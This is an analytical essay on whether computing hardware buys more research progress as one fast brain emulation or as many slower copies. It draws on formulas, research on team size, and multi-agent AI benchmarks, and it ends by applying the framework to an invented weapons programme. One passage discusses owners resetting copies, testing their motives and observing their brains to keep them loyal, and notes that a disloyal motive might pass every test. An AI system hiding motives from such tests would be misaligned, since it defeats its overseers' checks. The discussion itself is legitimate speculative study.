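The first tenfold increase in speed saves nine years, and the next hundredfold saves only one.

The formula slightly understates how well the copies perform, because it assumes that the others wait while one works through the chain. If they can do the divisible work during that time, 100 copies at s = 10 finish in one year, the same time the single emulation would take. Speeds above L × B/W then bring no further gain. So if the hardware an emulation needs is proportional to its speed, a mixture can match the single fast emulation but can't beat it.

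This changes when cost rises faster than speed. With a cost exponent α above 1, the budget supports n = B/s^α copies. Putting this into the first formula for T gives

T = L/s + (W − L) × s^(α − 1)/B.

As speed rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. T is smallest at the speed where a tiny further increase would shorten the chain by exactly as much as it lengthens the rest. The first term shrinks at the rate L/s², and the second grows at the rate (α − 1)(W − L) × s^(α − 2)/B. Setting the two equal and multiplying both sides by s² × B gives

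s^α = L × B / ((α − 1)(W − L)).

Since n = B/s^α, the best number of copies is

n = (α − 1)(W − L)/L.

This last formula does not depend on the budget, so an owner with more hardware should run the same number of copies, only faster. The next table applies the two formulas to projects of 1,000 years with B = 1,000.

| Dependent chain | 1,000 copies at human speed | Best choice if α = 4/3 | Best choice if α = 2 |
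|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 333 copies at s = 2.3, taking 1.8 years | 999 copies at s = 1, taking 2 years |
| 10 years | 11 years | 33 copies at s = 13, taking 3.1 years | 99 copies at s = 3.2, taking 6.3 years |
| 100 years | 101 years | 3 copies at s = 78, taking 5.1 years | 9 copies at s = 11, taking 19 years |
| 500 years | 501 years | 1 copy at s = 178, taking 5.6 years | 1 copy at s = 32, taking 32 years |

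If the chain makes up more than (α − 1)/α of the project, the formula gives fewer than one copy, so the owner should run a single emulation as fast as the budget allows. This threshold is a quarter of the project at α = 4/3 and half at α = 2.

The thinking-time formula also applies to the present-day chips described earlier. With 200,000 chips and a signal exchange of two microseconds per tick, an owner could run ten copies at s = 7.5 or one emulation at s = 32. The single emulation finishes sooner if the chain makes up more than about 15% of the project. If the exchange takes 8.6 microseconds, the owner could run ten copies at s = 5 or one at s = 10, and the single emulation finishes sooner only if the chain makes up more than about 43% of the project.

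L is the hardest number to estimate because researchers often learn which steps depend on which only as they go. A new idea can let them skip part of the chain or force them to add to it.

### What each extra mind costs a project

The discussion so far has assumed that copies can start work immediately and share their results without losing time. Slepnev argued for a single fast emulation on the grounds that real workers do neither. If one person could solve a problem given enough time, Slepnev argued, running that person a thousand times faster is more efficient than hiring a thousand people, who would each have to learn the problem and then spend time dividing it up.

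Learning the background can take more total work than the project itself. If newcomers need two years to master it, a thousand of them spend 2,000 years learning, twice as long as the whole project in the tables. One emulation at s = 1,000 finishes the same two years of learning in under 18 hours. This argument is much weaker if the slower emulations are copies of one that has already learned the background.

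Software managers know the problem as Brooks's law. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers take up their trainers' time, the manager has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Brooks drew this rule of thumb from experience and presented it as a deliberate oversimplification.

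The number of pairs who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If each of a thousand copies spent one minute a week talking with every other copy, each would spend nearly 17 hours a week in conversation. Organisations avoid this by dividing people into groups that communicate through managers, but then information reaches most people late and in summary.

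Yudkowsky uses a chess game to illustrate how much ability is lost when many people think as a group. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people. The team chose its moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, which played far better than its best members could have alone. Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months.

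The game is weak evidence about copies, as Yudkowsky partly concedes. Most of the voters were much worse at chess than Kasparov, whereas copies of him would not have been. Kasparov was also reading the team's discussions. But Yudkowsky's explanation applies to copies too. The team's members could share their analysis of a position only by putting it into words, and copies that have begun to diverge face the same limit. A single brain can remember its earlier work without needing an explanation of it.

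### Duplicated effort and diminishing returns

Yudkowsky also argues that science gains much more from added time than from added scientists. In his judgement, science made about as much progress between 1970 and 2010 as between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He points out that Intel could afford to hire more researchers but does not double their number to release new chips twice as fast, presumably because each generation of chips depends on discoveries made for the last. Shulman suggests that Intel may instead be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

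Yudkowsky admits that he knows few scientific fields well, and what the slow progress implies for copies depends on its cause. If discoveries depend on one another, extra copies will be no more useful than extra scientists. If the later problems were harder, the comparison is weak evidence about how well scientists work in parallel. Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people organise science, and a group of copies working for one owner might avoid some of those failings.

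He also does not conclude that speed is the best investment for every kind of mind. He doubts that faster hardware will be a key factor in the growth of artificial intelligence, because he expects better algorithms to matter more. Improving an emulation's algorithms would be harder, since nobody would know how to redesign the brain.

Hanson expects research returns to diminish steeply whether the owner adds researchers or speeds them up. Where anyone has measured it, he writes, progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a thousand times as many would achieve about 32 times as much. He was answering readers who imagined a million excellent emulations, each running a million times faster than a person, advancing AI research a hundred billion times faster than today's researchers. Such a workforce would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, so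 the economy would first have to grow a great deal. He also argues that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research.

Other estimates are lower still. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of how new knowledge depends on research resources. If new knowledge is proportional to resources raised to a power λ, the average estimate of λ is around 0.2. Doubling resources would then produce only about 15% more new knowledge, and multiplying them by a thousand would produce about four times as much. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work.

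The individual estimates vary widely, and Sequeira and Neves find some evidence of publication bias. The estimates come from research on economic growth, where rival firms and countries often race for the same discovery and do not share what they learn. One owner could assign different tasks to different copies, so 0.2 is probably too pessimistic for a single well-run project.

Combining λ with the cost exponent shows how far speed is worth buying. Suppose n copies produce n^λ times as much as one copy at the same speed. With n = B/s^α, their combined rate of progress is

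n^λ × s = B^λ × s^(1 − α × λ).

This rises with speed as long as α × λ is less than 1. If progress follows Hanson's square root, speed is worth buying until α reaches 2. If λ is 0.2, it is worth buying until α reaches 5. On present-day chips with a two-microsecond exchange, α reaches 2 at s = 25 and 5 at s = 40, so duplicated effort justifies putting well over 100,000 chips behind one emulation before starting a second. (If the exchange takes longer on larger machines, the best speeds are lower.)

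Hanson also applies diminishing returns to speed, but his square-root evidence concerns the number of researchers. Colleagues duplicate each other's work because they do it at the same time, and running the whole team faster doesn't add duplication. A team that needs ten years for a project would need ten subjective years at any speed, if it never has to wait for anything outside the team. His point about innovation from outside formal research is a better reason to doubt the value of speed for a whole economy than for one project with a defined goal.

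Team size is also related to the kind of work a team produces. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams more often introduced new ideas that later work built on instead of earlier ones, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it does not simply reflect who joins them. The comparison does not show which kind of team would finish a given project sooner.

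### What a second mind can add

Gwern pointed out an asymmetry that favours speed. Given a thousand times as long, one processor can do all the work of a thousand running in parallel, but a thousand processors often cannot speed up work that has to happen in order. By the same reasoning, one emulation at s = 1,000 could do the jobs of a thousand copies at s = 1 in turn and finish when they would.

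Unlike a processor, a mind remembers its earlier jobs, so someone who has spent ten years on one approach may find it hard to try another with an open mind. One reader of Kaufman's essay on emulation suggested that mathematics would get much further with a thousand people working for a million years than with 100 million people working for ten. Another thought it was a toss-up, and compared research to climbing hills in the dark. A few climbers with plenty of time may all end up on top of small hills, while one of 100 million may happen to start at the foot of a mountain.

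The value of many starting points depends on how much the attempts differ. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that applies when someone can score every attempt and keep the best. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is expected to score about μ + σ × √(2 ln N) when N is large. More exactly, the expected best score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

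Copies of one person differ less than different people do, and repeated guesses by the same person give some idea of how much less. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses by visitors to Dutch casinos, who competed for a share of €100,000 by estimating the number of objects in a large transparent container. Many guessed several times. Averaging two guesses from the same person gave a better estimate than either alone, but after allowing for what people learned between guesses, even an unlimited number of guesses from one person was worth only about as much as single guesses from 1.5 people.

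Each guess a person makes contains two kinds of error. One varies from guess to guess and averages out. The other is the person's tendency to guess high or low, which stays the same however often they try. Van Dolder and van den Assem found that this tendency had about twice the variance of the first kind of error. A thousand emulations of one person would presumably share the same tendency.

Copies are more useful when someone can identify and keep their best attempt than when their attempts are averaged. If research attempts varied in the same proportions as the guesses, a third of the variance would be between attempts by the same person. The best of a thousand attempts by copies of an average person would then be about as good as the best of 20 attempts, each by a different person. This is only an illustration, since solving a research problem is very different from guessing the number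 of objects in a container.

Copies could be more varied than these figures suggest. A casino visitor remembers the first guess when making the second, but a copy would not know what another copy had guessed. Copies would also diverge over time. In the casino data, the correlation between a person's first two guesses was over 0.8 when they made both at once, but about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart.

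None of this is a reason to prefer many copies to one faster emulation if the computing power an emulation needs is proportional to its speed. A fast emulation could start each attempt from the same saved state, with no memory of the others, and produce the same variety as the copies in the same wall-clock time. Getting more variety requires emulations of different people, which could run side by side or take turns on the same hardware at a higher speed.

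A fresh copy of a researcher has no stake in an idea that another copy has defended for years, so it may notice a slip in the reasoning. It is much less likely to notice an error that comes from something the original person never understood. A colleague trained in another field would be more likely to catch that kind of error, whether the colleague runs at the same time or afterwards.

Specialised knowledge is a stronger reason to run several minds, because nobody can master everything a large project needs. Slepnev thought one person could cover much of it, and gave the mathematician John von Neumann as an example. Another of Kaufman's readers suggested that copies of von Neumann could each spend a few subjective months on a different field and outdo the world's best specialists in it. A third replied that von Neumann would not have been the best at every job, because even the most gifted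 people are better at some things than others.

A fast emulation can study many fields in little wall-clock time. At s = 1,000, three years of study in each of 20 fields takes 22 days. But the emulation lives through 60 subjective years in that time, and by the end it will have forgotten much of what it learned first. If Hanson is right that minds become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, no single mind could finish a 1,000-year project, and each would have to hand over to a successor. If each mind works for 50 subjective years and spends the first five learning what its predecessors did, the project takes 23 minds and a little over 1,100 subjective years. Handing over therefore adds about a tenth to the work, far less than training a thousand newcomers at once would add.

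### Tests on reasoning programs

Researchers can test these arguments on AI language models, though not on emulations. Like emulations, these models can be copied and run for as long as researchers like. Many of the tests fix the total amount of computing and compare one long attempt with several short ones, the same choice an owner faces under the budget rule.

Whether a team does better than a single agent depends heavily on the structure of the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools and equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at once, a team with a coordinator scored 63%, against 35% for one agent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse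 than one agent. The single agent scored 57%, the team with a coordinator 28%, and agents working independently 17%.

The records of the Minecraft runs show why. A single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the materials, although both pieces of information were available to every agent, so only the third agent did necessary work. On software repairs, where one agent already did fairly well, teams scored 2 to 15% lower.

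Two other comparisons favour a single line of thought when each step depends on earlier ones. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that one agent matched or beat teams with the same thinking budget on questions that require several linked steps. Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that passing information between agents can lose some of it but never add any. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks carried out one step at a time. Taking a majority vote among several quick answers at each step helped only slightly, much less than letting the model reason at length.

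On mathematics and other short problems, the results conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that attempts building on earlier ones beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on competition mathematics, where the scores were 77% and 30%. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, on the same budget, several separate lines of thought were about 22% more accurate than a single one prompted to keep going. The results may differ because a model that reviews a finished attempt can correct it, while one that has to keep going may abandon a right answer. In coding tests, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that neither eight quick attempts nor one with longer reasoning was consistently better.

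More capable models seem to make better use of one long attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A problem was counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, which favours the ten short attempts because in practice someone has to recognise the right answer. On difficult exam questions, the average score was 42% with one long attempt and 61% with ten short ones. On research-level mathematics, the scores were 63% and 65%, a negligible difference on 12 problems, and three of the newer models did worse with short attempts. On all five sets of problems, newer models tended to gain less from using short attempts.

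The clearest result against long attempts comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave agents 12 practical tasks, such as speeding up software and writing formal proofs, and a program that could score every solution. On one task, agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing notes for six hours, the same total time as one agent working for twelve, raised the average by 5.4 points.

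They also compared ways of organising a hundred agents. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of a hundred lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a task of formalising a difficult mathematical theorem, the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19. A single team of a hundred did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Wang and colleagues note that large groups of people also tend to settle on one solution too early.

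Agents working together still sometimes duplicated each other's effort. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that built the same software feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

The results for dependent tasks probably apply to human minds better than those for long sessions. A step that needs an earlier result has to wait for it, whether a person or an agent is doing the work. But an agent's performance often declines as its working record fills up, and *Stateless Language Agents* describes agents that repeatedly declared their work optimal and stopped, despite prompts to continue. People also get stuck, but they form lasting memories and can get better at a job over years. An emulation would probably gain more from doubling its working time than an agent does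 from its second six hours. The tests also lasted only hours, so they provide little evidence about projects that take a person decades.

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power for experiments. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than the median, and a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best in the world, and 50 years, which represents one year of work by automated researchers who are 50 times faster than people.

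They expect SlowCorp to achieve no more in its week than NormalCorp does in about a tenth of its year. They argue that if being slower and smaller hurts a company that much, being faster and larger should help about as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times faster than NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-years, so even this guess implies steeply diminishing returns to thinking when the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

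The companies differ in speed, numbers and quality, so comparing them cannot directly show which matters most. But Greenblatt and Lifland do suggest how to discount the extra workers. They treat going from 800 to 4,000 researchers as worth about 5^0.7, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 as worth about 50^0.3, each roughly a threefold gain. If the gains multiply, having 50 times as many researchers accounts for a factor of about three in the twentyfold guess, which leaves a factor of about six for working 50 times faster and having better people.

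## Training one emulation fast and then copying it, and other mixtures

An owner can change the number of copies and their speed partway through a project. The same hardware can run one emulation fast while it learns, then run many copies of it more slowly.

Suppose an expert needs ten subjective years of training and the owner has a hardware budget of B = 1,000. If hardware use is proportional to speed, one emulation at s = 1,000 finishes training in under four days. The owner can then fork it into a thousand copies at human speed, each of which remembers all ten years. If the owner forked it first and trained every copy separately at human speed, the training would take ten calendar years and a thousand times as much thinking.

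Shulman described this sequence in his 2008 Overcoming Bias post. A project that lacks some expertise can run an emulation at high speed until it has caught up on the field, which takes less time than hiring and training people, and then copy it many times. After that, only the supply of hardware limits how many experts the project has.

Four days is enough only for training that uses books, recordings and simulated exercises. If six months of the ten years are spent on experiments with real equipment, the training takes at least six months. Training also takes much longer on present-day chips. On 200,000 of them, with a signal exchange of two microseconds, one emulation runs at s = 32 and completes the ten years of training in 114 days. The owner can then fork it into ten copies that run at s = 7.5. Training it at s = 7.5 from the start would take 16 months.

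### When to stop training and start copying

Gwern suggested running one emulation on a premium processor and forking it as soon as possible to many slow, efficient ones. Only one emulation has to learn a problem, however many copies share the result, but each subjective year of thinking uses more hardware time on a fast processor. With B = 1,000 and hardware use proportional to s^α, the fastest single emulation runs at s = 178 if α = 4/3, and each of its subjective years uses 5.6 times as much hardware time as a year at human speed. If α = 2, it runs at s = 32 and each year uses 32 times as much.

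The fast emulation should therefore do only the steps that depend on one another, and leave the rest to copies at human speed. One emulation with the whole budget runs at s = B^(1/α), so a project of W years with a dependent chain of L years takes

T = L/B^(1/α) + (W − L)/B.

The table applies this to the 1,000-year projects from the discussion of research and compares it with the best choice for an owner who keeps the same speed throughout.

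| Dependent chain | α = 4/3, one speed throughout | α = 4/3, fast and then copied | α = 2, one speed throughout | α = 2, fast and then copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 1.0 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 years | 5.1 years | 1.5 years | 19 years | 4.1 years |
| 500 years | 5.6 years | 3.3 years | 32 years | 16 years |

If α = 1, switching saves no time, because a single fast emulation already finishes as soon as the budget allows. The gains at higher exponents assume that the same machines can do both jobs, that switching between them takes no time, and that the copies' results are easy to pass on. If dependent steps are scattered through the project, the fast emulation has to learn the copies' findings from their reports before each new step, because nobody knows how to merge the memories of two copies.

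Copies can share general training and then specialize. Suppose ten specialists each need six years of general training and four years in their own field. Training them separately, one after another, at s = 1,000 would take 100 subjective years, or 37 days. If the owner instead trains one emulation for six years and starts each specialist from that saved state, the total is 46 subjective years, or 17 days, and each specialist has experienced only ten of those years.

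The owner can also train several candidates and copy only the best. Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose results vary widely and workers whose results vary little. Shulman imagined thousands or millions of copies of one emulation taking different courses, with the best performers becoming the templates for the next round. That would take a very large budget. With B = 1,000, each ten-year course adds 3.7 days, so ten courses take 37 days and a hundred take a year.

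### Fast leaders and slower workers

Emulations in one organisation can also run at different speeds at the same time. Hanson lists seven influences on how fast an emulation should run:

1. An emulation that controls a body or machine should react about as fast as it moves, so small, quick bodies call for faster minds.
2. Emulations that often talk to each other benefit from similar speeds, and those that often talk to people should stay near human speed.
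3. Delays in conversation limit the speed of emulations that are far apart.
4. Speed is worth more if a project would otherwise take a large part of the time in which the economy doubles, or if rivals are racing to finish.
5. In a negotiation or argument, a faster mind can out-think the other side.
6. When two tasks need close coordination, one fast emulation can do both, instead of two emulations doing one each and talking.
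7. If a worker should be away from a task as little as possible, it can sleep and relax at high speed.

Hanson expects programmers and managers to run fast, mainly for the sake of coordination. He suggests that one very fast emulation might fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a big organisation, although it would lose time switching between tasks.

In one of Hanson's examples, a firm has 256 workers and 64 line managers running at human speed, and a chief executive running 21 times as fast (s = 21). If every manager had four subordinates, the firm would need 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 managers above the line managers, so the chief executive in effect does 21 jobs. Hanson suggests that line managers could speed up temporarily for meetings with the chief executive.

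A commenter on LessWrong asked why the firm wouldn't instead run 16 workers, four line managers and the chief executive all at s = 16. They would do the same work in the same time, with 21 minds to hold in memory instead of 321. The difference is large on present-day chips. With an exchange of two microseconds, the firm with slow workers would need about 6.5 million H100s and the uniformly fast one about 1.1 million. (If the exchange takes 8.6 microseconds, no emulation can reach s = 16.)

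Other commenters defended the slower workers. One argued that fast workers would be harder to coordinate, but the first commenter pointed out that Hanson's chief executive has 64 line managers, while the chief executive in the alternative has only four. Fewer, faster workers should be easier to coordinate. Another suggested that slower workers can deal with distant people and machines without noticing a delay, but could not see why this would matter more for workers than for their boss. A better reason to use many slower workers is that a firm may need 256 different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages.

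Hanson answers that most tasks have to be done by a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner. That may be true of most jobs in an economy, but not of an owner who wants one result as early as possible. For such an owner, slow workers make most sense when the work itself is slow, such as watching over a week-long experiment, where an emulation gains nothing from running at s = 1,000.

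Resting at high speed makes a worker more available without making the hardware more productive. Suppose an emulation works for 12 subjective hours a day, as Hanson thinks many might, and rests for the other 12. If it rests at twelve times its working speed, it is away for one hour in 13 instead of half the time. If cost is proportional to speed, the rest uses twelve times the hardware for a twelfth as long, so the owner still pays the same for each hour of work.

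### What long subjective time does to a mind

At s = 1,000, an emulation works through a forty-year career in 15 days. Whether the owner can keep the same emulation running for months depends on how a mind changes over centuries, and no human has lived that long.

Hanson expects that emulations will have to retire within a few subjective centuries because he thinks a system that has adapted to one setting tends to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He defends this hypothesis in *Why Does Software Rot?* and sees the pattern in brains, software, product designs, species and single cells.

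In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire took the opposite view. His main example is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed to its 20 million lines of code, and he says this has made it far more flexible. He attributes much of the decline in ageing people to physical damage, such as lost neurons and inflammation, which would not affect a mind made of software.

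Hanson replied by distinguishing a system's architecture from its content, which programmers can change without disturbing the rest. He argued that Linux could grow because its architecture suited a stable set of problems. When a problem needs a different architecture, programmers usually have to start again. This is a reasonable account of software, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because Hanson can explain any old system that stays flexible by saying its architecture never had to change. It also leaves open how much of a mind is architecture.

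Commenters on Hanson's post thought that biology and incentives were enough to explain why older scientists resist new theories. One pointed out that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, though their tasks never change. If cell ageing is the whole explanation, an emulation that leaves it out could stay flexible for much longer than a person. But in December 2015 Lemire argued that people would become more rigid even without any biological cause. Someone with five years of experience in one programming language has little reason to learn another, and much of what people know is of little use in a new field.

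Artificial neural networks provide some evidence that learning can make later learning harder. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained each of eight small language models on a repeating sequence of eight languages. After each round, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but every model eventually got slower at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first round, and one with 83 million parameters began to decline after the seventh.

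Larger models lasted longer, but doubling a model's size delayed the decline by only about 77%. Three of the models also declined when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task were not the only cause. The researchers found no explanation that fitted every model. The effect was small, and brains learn by different rules, so an owner could not use these results to predict when an emulation would decline. But the results do show that a learning system with no tissue to damage can lose some of its ability to learn.

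The loss may be partly preventable. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks suffer less when their tasks change gradually. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that raising a network's learning rate again, so that each example changes it more, can restore many of the conditions that helped it learn early in training. An owner could easily change an emulation's work gradually. Making its synapses more changeable would be riskier, because the same synapses hold its memories.

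Hanson's claim is plausible, but the figure of a few centuries is a guess. People stay productive for several decades, so a faithful emulation should too. A project that needs twenty or thirty subjective years from one mind therefore does not depend on who is right.

Running an emulation faster could make its errors a problem sooner. djbinder warns that if the rules for how synapses change are slightly wrong, the emulation may drift from the original person, much as long-term drug use alters someone's mood, learning and personality. Such errors would build up with subjective time, so at s = 1,000 a flaw that takes ten subjective years to show would appear in the first week, perhaps before anyone outside had noticed a change.

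### Isolation and starting again

A single fast emulation is also cut off from everyone who runs at human speed. At s = 1,000, it works alone for almost three subjective years between daily checks by its supervisors. A forty-year subjective career would take about two weeks of real time, and by the end the emulation would be dealing with colleagues it had last known well decades ago.

Companions at the same speed would help, though they use part of the budget. With B = 1,000, five emulations can run together at s = 200. Ten years of training then take 18 days, compared with under four days for one emulation at s = 1,000. Hanson expects owners to copy whole teams together, and many of these teams to socialise mostly among themselves.

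Going back to a saved state would undo both the isolation and the ageing. An emulation restored from a state saved two weeks ago has missed only two weeks of the outside world. Its predecessor can leave notes about what it learned in its forty years, but the new emulation must relearn whatever the predecessor could not put into words, such as a feel for which approaches are likely to fail. A later saved state keeps more of the knowledge but also more of the ageing.

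The owner can pause the predecessor rather than delete it, and wake it when its successor has a question. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford to save their state every five subjective minutes. But djbinder's figures imply that storing each saved state would cost $40,000 a month, and at that price an owner would keep far fewer.

### Cooperation among copies that the owner resets

Shulman's 2010 paper describes organisations that routinely reset emulations. These "superorganisms" are groups of related emulations willing to let their owner delete them to further the group's aims. As in Kaufman's essay, copies of a person at their best do the short tasks, and the owner deletes each copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, because no copy works while tired or bored. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or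 three.

Resetting could also keep copies loyal. The owner can put copies of one saved state through staged situations and psychological tests, and observe activity in the emulated brain directly. Every later copy starts with the motives the owner tested. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time, before experience can change its values. Hanson adds that emulations in unusual situations would suspect a test and behave especially reliably. But if the original person hid a disloyal motive from all the tests, every copy would have it.

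Identical values don't guarantee cooperation either. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to the paper, pointed out that copies of someone who puts the individual first would each look after themselves. The owner needs to copy someone who cares more about the shared aim than about the survival of any one copy.

Such people may exist. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for a country might accept being deleted many times if other copies carried on. Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember. But Hanson's *How Culturally Plastic?* quotes a critic who would consider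 an offer to upload his mind and destroy his body a threat of murder, and who expects emulations to react the same way. An owner can select volunteers who disagree with the critic, but volunteers may change their minds when they actually face deletion.

Hanson doubts that the owner needs such devotion. He argues that an emulation can agree, before it is copied, to the terms of its copies' lives, including when they will end, and that ordinary contracts and property rights can handle most of the rest. He also thinks that selecting minds for extreme team loyalty would make them worse in other ways, perhaps less mentally agile. These arguments are stronger for an economy with courts than for a secret project, where a copy that broke its agreement could do great damage before anyone enforced it.

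His objection about innovation matters more for research. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine it all in one mind. If the owner keeps returning to a single saved state, the copies stay alike but lose those adaptations. The best all-round emulation may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

One way to limit the loss is to let a leader keep its memories while the copies that work for it are temporary. The leader then has to read their reports. If each copy works for an hour and leaves a report that takes three minutes to read, a leader at the same speed could keep up with at most 20 copies, with no time for anything else. At ten times their speed, it could read the 20 reports in a tenth of its time and spend the rest thinking about them.

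## Which use of the hardware speeds up weapons research more

A weapons programme consists of thinking, computer runs, and building and testing. Faster emulations shorten the thinking, and extra copies do too, to the extent that the work can be divided among them. Neither makes a factory deliver a part sooner or a test flight take less time.

Let R be the years of wall-clock time that the programme spends waiting for things that neither speed nor copies can shorten. Adding it to the thinking-time formula gives

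T = L/s + (W − L)/(n × s) + R.

A computer run counts towards R if it takes the same time however many processors it has. If such a run takes an hour, an emulation at s = 1,000 would live through six weeks before seeing the result. An owner can often shorten a run by giving it more processors, and that run doesn't belong in R, though the processors may have to be taken from the emulations.

Suppose a four-year chain of thinking includes 200 such runs, with about a week of thought before each. At human speed, the runs add only eight days to the four years. At s = 1,000, each week of thought takes ten and a half minutes, so waiting for the computer takes up 85% of the time. The thinking alone would take a day and a half, but the whole chain takes almost ten days, which is only 150 times faster than at human speed.

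The owner can pause an emulation during a run and use its processors for another. In this example, each emulation uses the processors for 10.5 minutes out of every 70.5, so six emulations could take turns on hardware that can run one at a time. But on present-day chips, a paused emulation still fills the memory, so the owner has to move about two petabytes out of the chips and another two petabytes in before the next emulation can start. Swapping is clearly worthwhile during a test that takes a month, but may not be during a run that takes an hour.

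### An invented programme

In this made-up example, a programme needs 5,000 years of thinking, four of which must be done in sequence, and one year of unavoidable waiting (W = 5,000, L = 4 and R = 1). The numbers do not describe any real weapon. The table shows how many years the programme takes with a small and a large amount of hardware, both when the hardware an emulation needs is proportional to its speed (α = 1) and when it rises slightly faster than speed (α = 1.2).

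| Speedup (s) | B = 1,000, α = 1 | B = 1,000, α = 1.2 | B = 1,000,000, α = 1 | B = 1,000,000, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | Too expensive | 1.01 | 1.02 |

On the small budget with proportional cost, running emulations at ten times human speed saves 3.6 years, and increasing that to a thousand times saves only another 0.4. The remaining six years consist of one year of waiting and five years of thinking that can be divided among emulations, and only more hardware can shorten the thinking.

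If α = 1.2, the best choice on the small budget is about 250 copies at three times human speed. At s = 100, the hardware can run only four copies, and the programme takes 13.6 years, longer than with a thousand copies at human speed. An owner who can run one fast emulation for the chain and then switch to a thousand slow copies, as described earlier, could still finish in about six years.

These figures probably exaggerate how much speed helps on the small budget, because they assume that the divisible work stops whenever the programme waits for the chain or a test. If that work can continue throughout, a thousand copies at human speed finish in five years, and no higher speed would finish sooner.

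On the large budget, whether the work can overlap makes almost no difference, because a million copies finish the divisible part in two days. At human speed they then spend four years on the chain, with most of them idle. At s = 1,000 the chain takes a day and a half, and nearly all the remaining time is waiting. Doubling the hardware would save less than a day, while cutting the waiting by a tenth would save five weeks.

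The ratio W/L, here 1,250, is a rough guide to whether an owner should use the hardware for more copies or for faster ones. If the hardware can run fewer than 1,250 copies at human speed, the divisible work takes longer than the chain. The owner then needs as much total thinking as possible, and should run many copies at a speed low enough that the hardware each one needs stays proportional to its speed. If the hardware can run far more than 1,250 copies at human speed, most of them would be idle, so the owner should run fewer copies faster.

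### How kinds of weapons work differ

Software development and code-breaking consist mostly of thinking and computer runs. Programmers can test much of their work within minutes, and code-breakers need no factory or test range. Both may need information about a rival's systems that nobody can deduce, but otherwise R can be small. A thousandfold speedup could help most in these fields.

Aircraft, missiles and nuclear devices have a much larger R, because someone has to make materials, build parts and test whether they work. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Navy officer Sean Lavelle argues that these steps will limit how fast weapons are developed once machines can do the thinking. Lavelle is writing about human-level AI, but the argument applies to emulations too. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every stage, from basic research to production.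 Once skilled thinking is abundant, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, wind tunnels, test ranges and factories that can switch quickly between designs.

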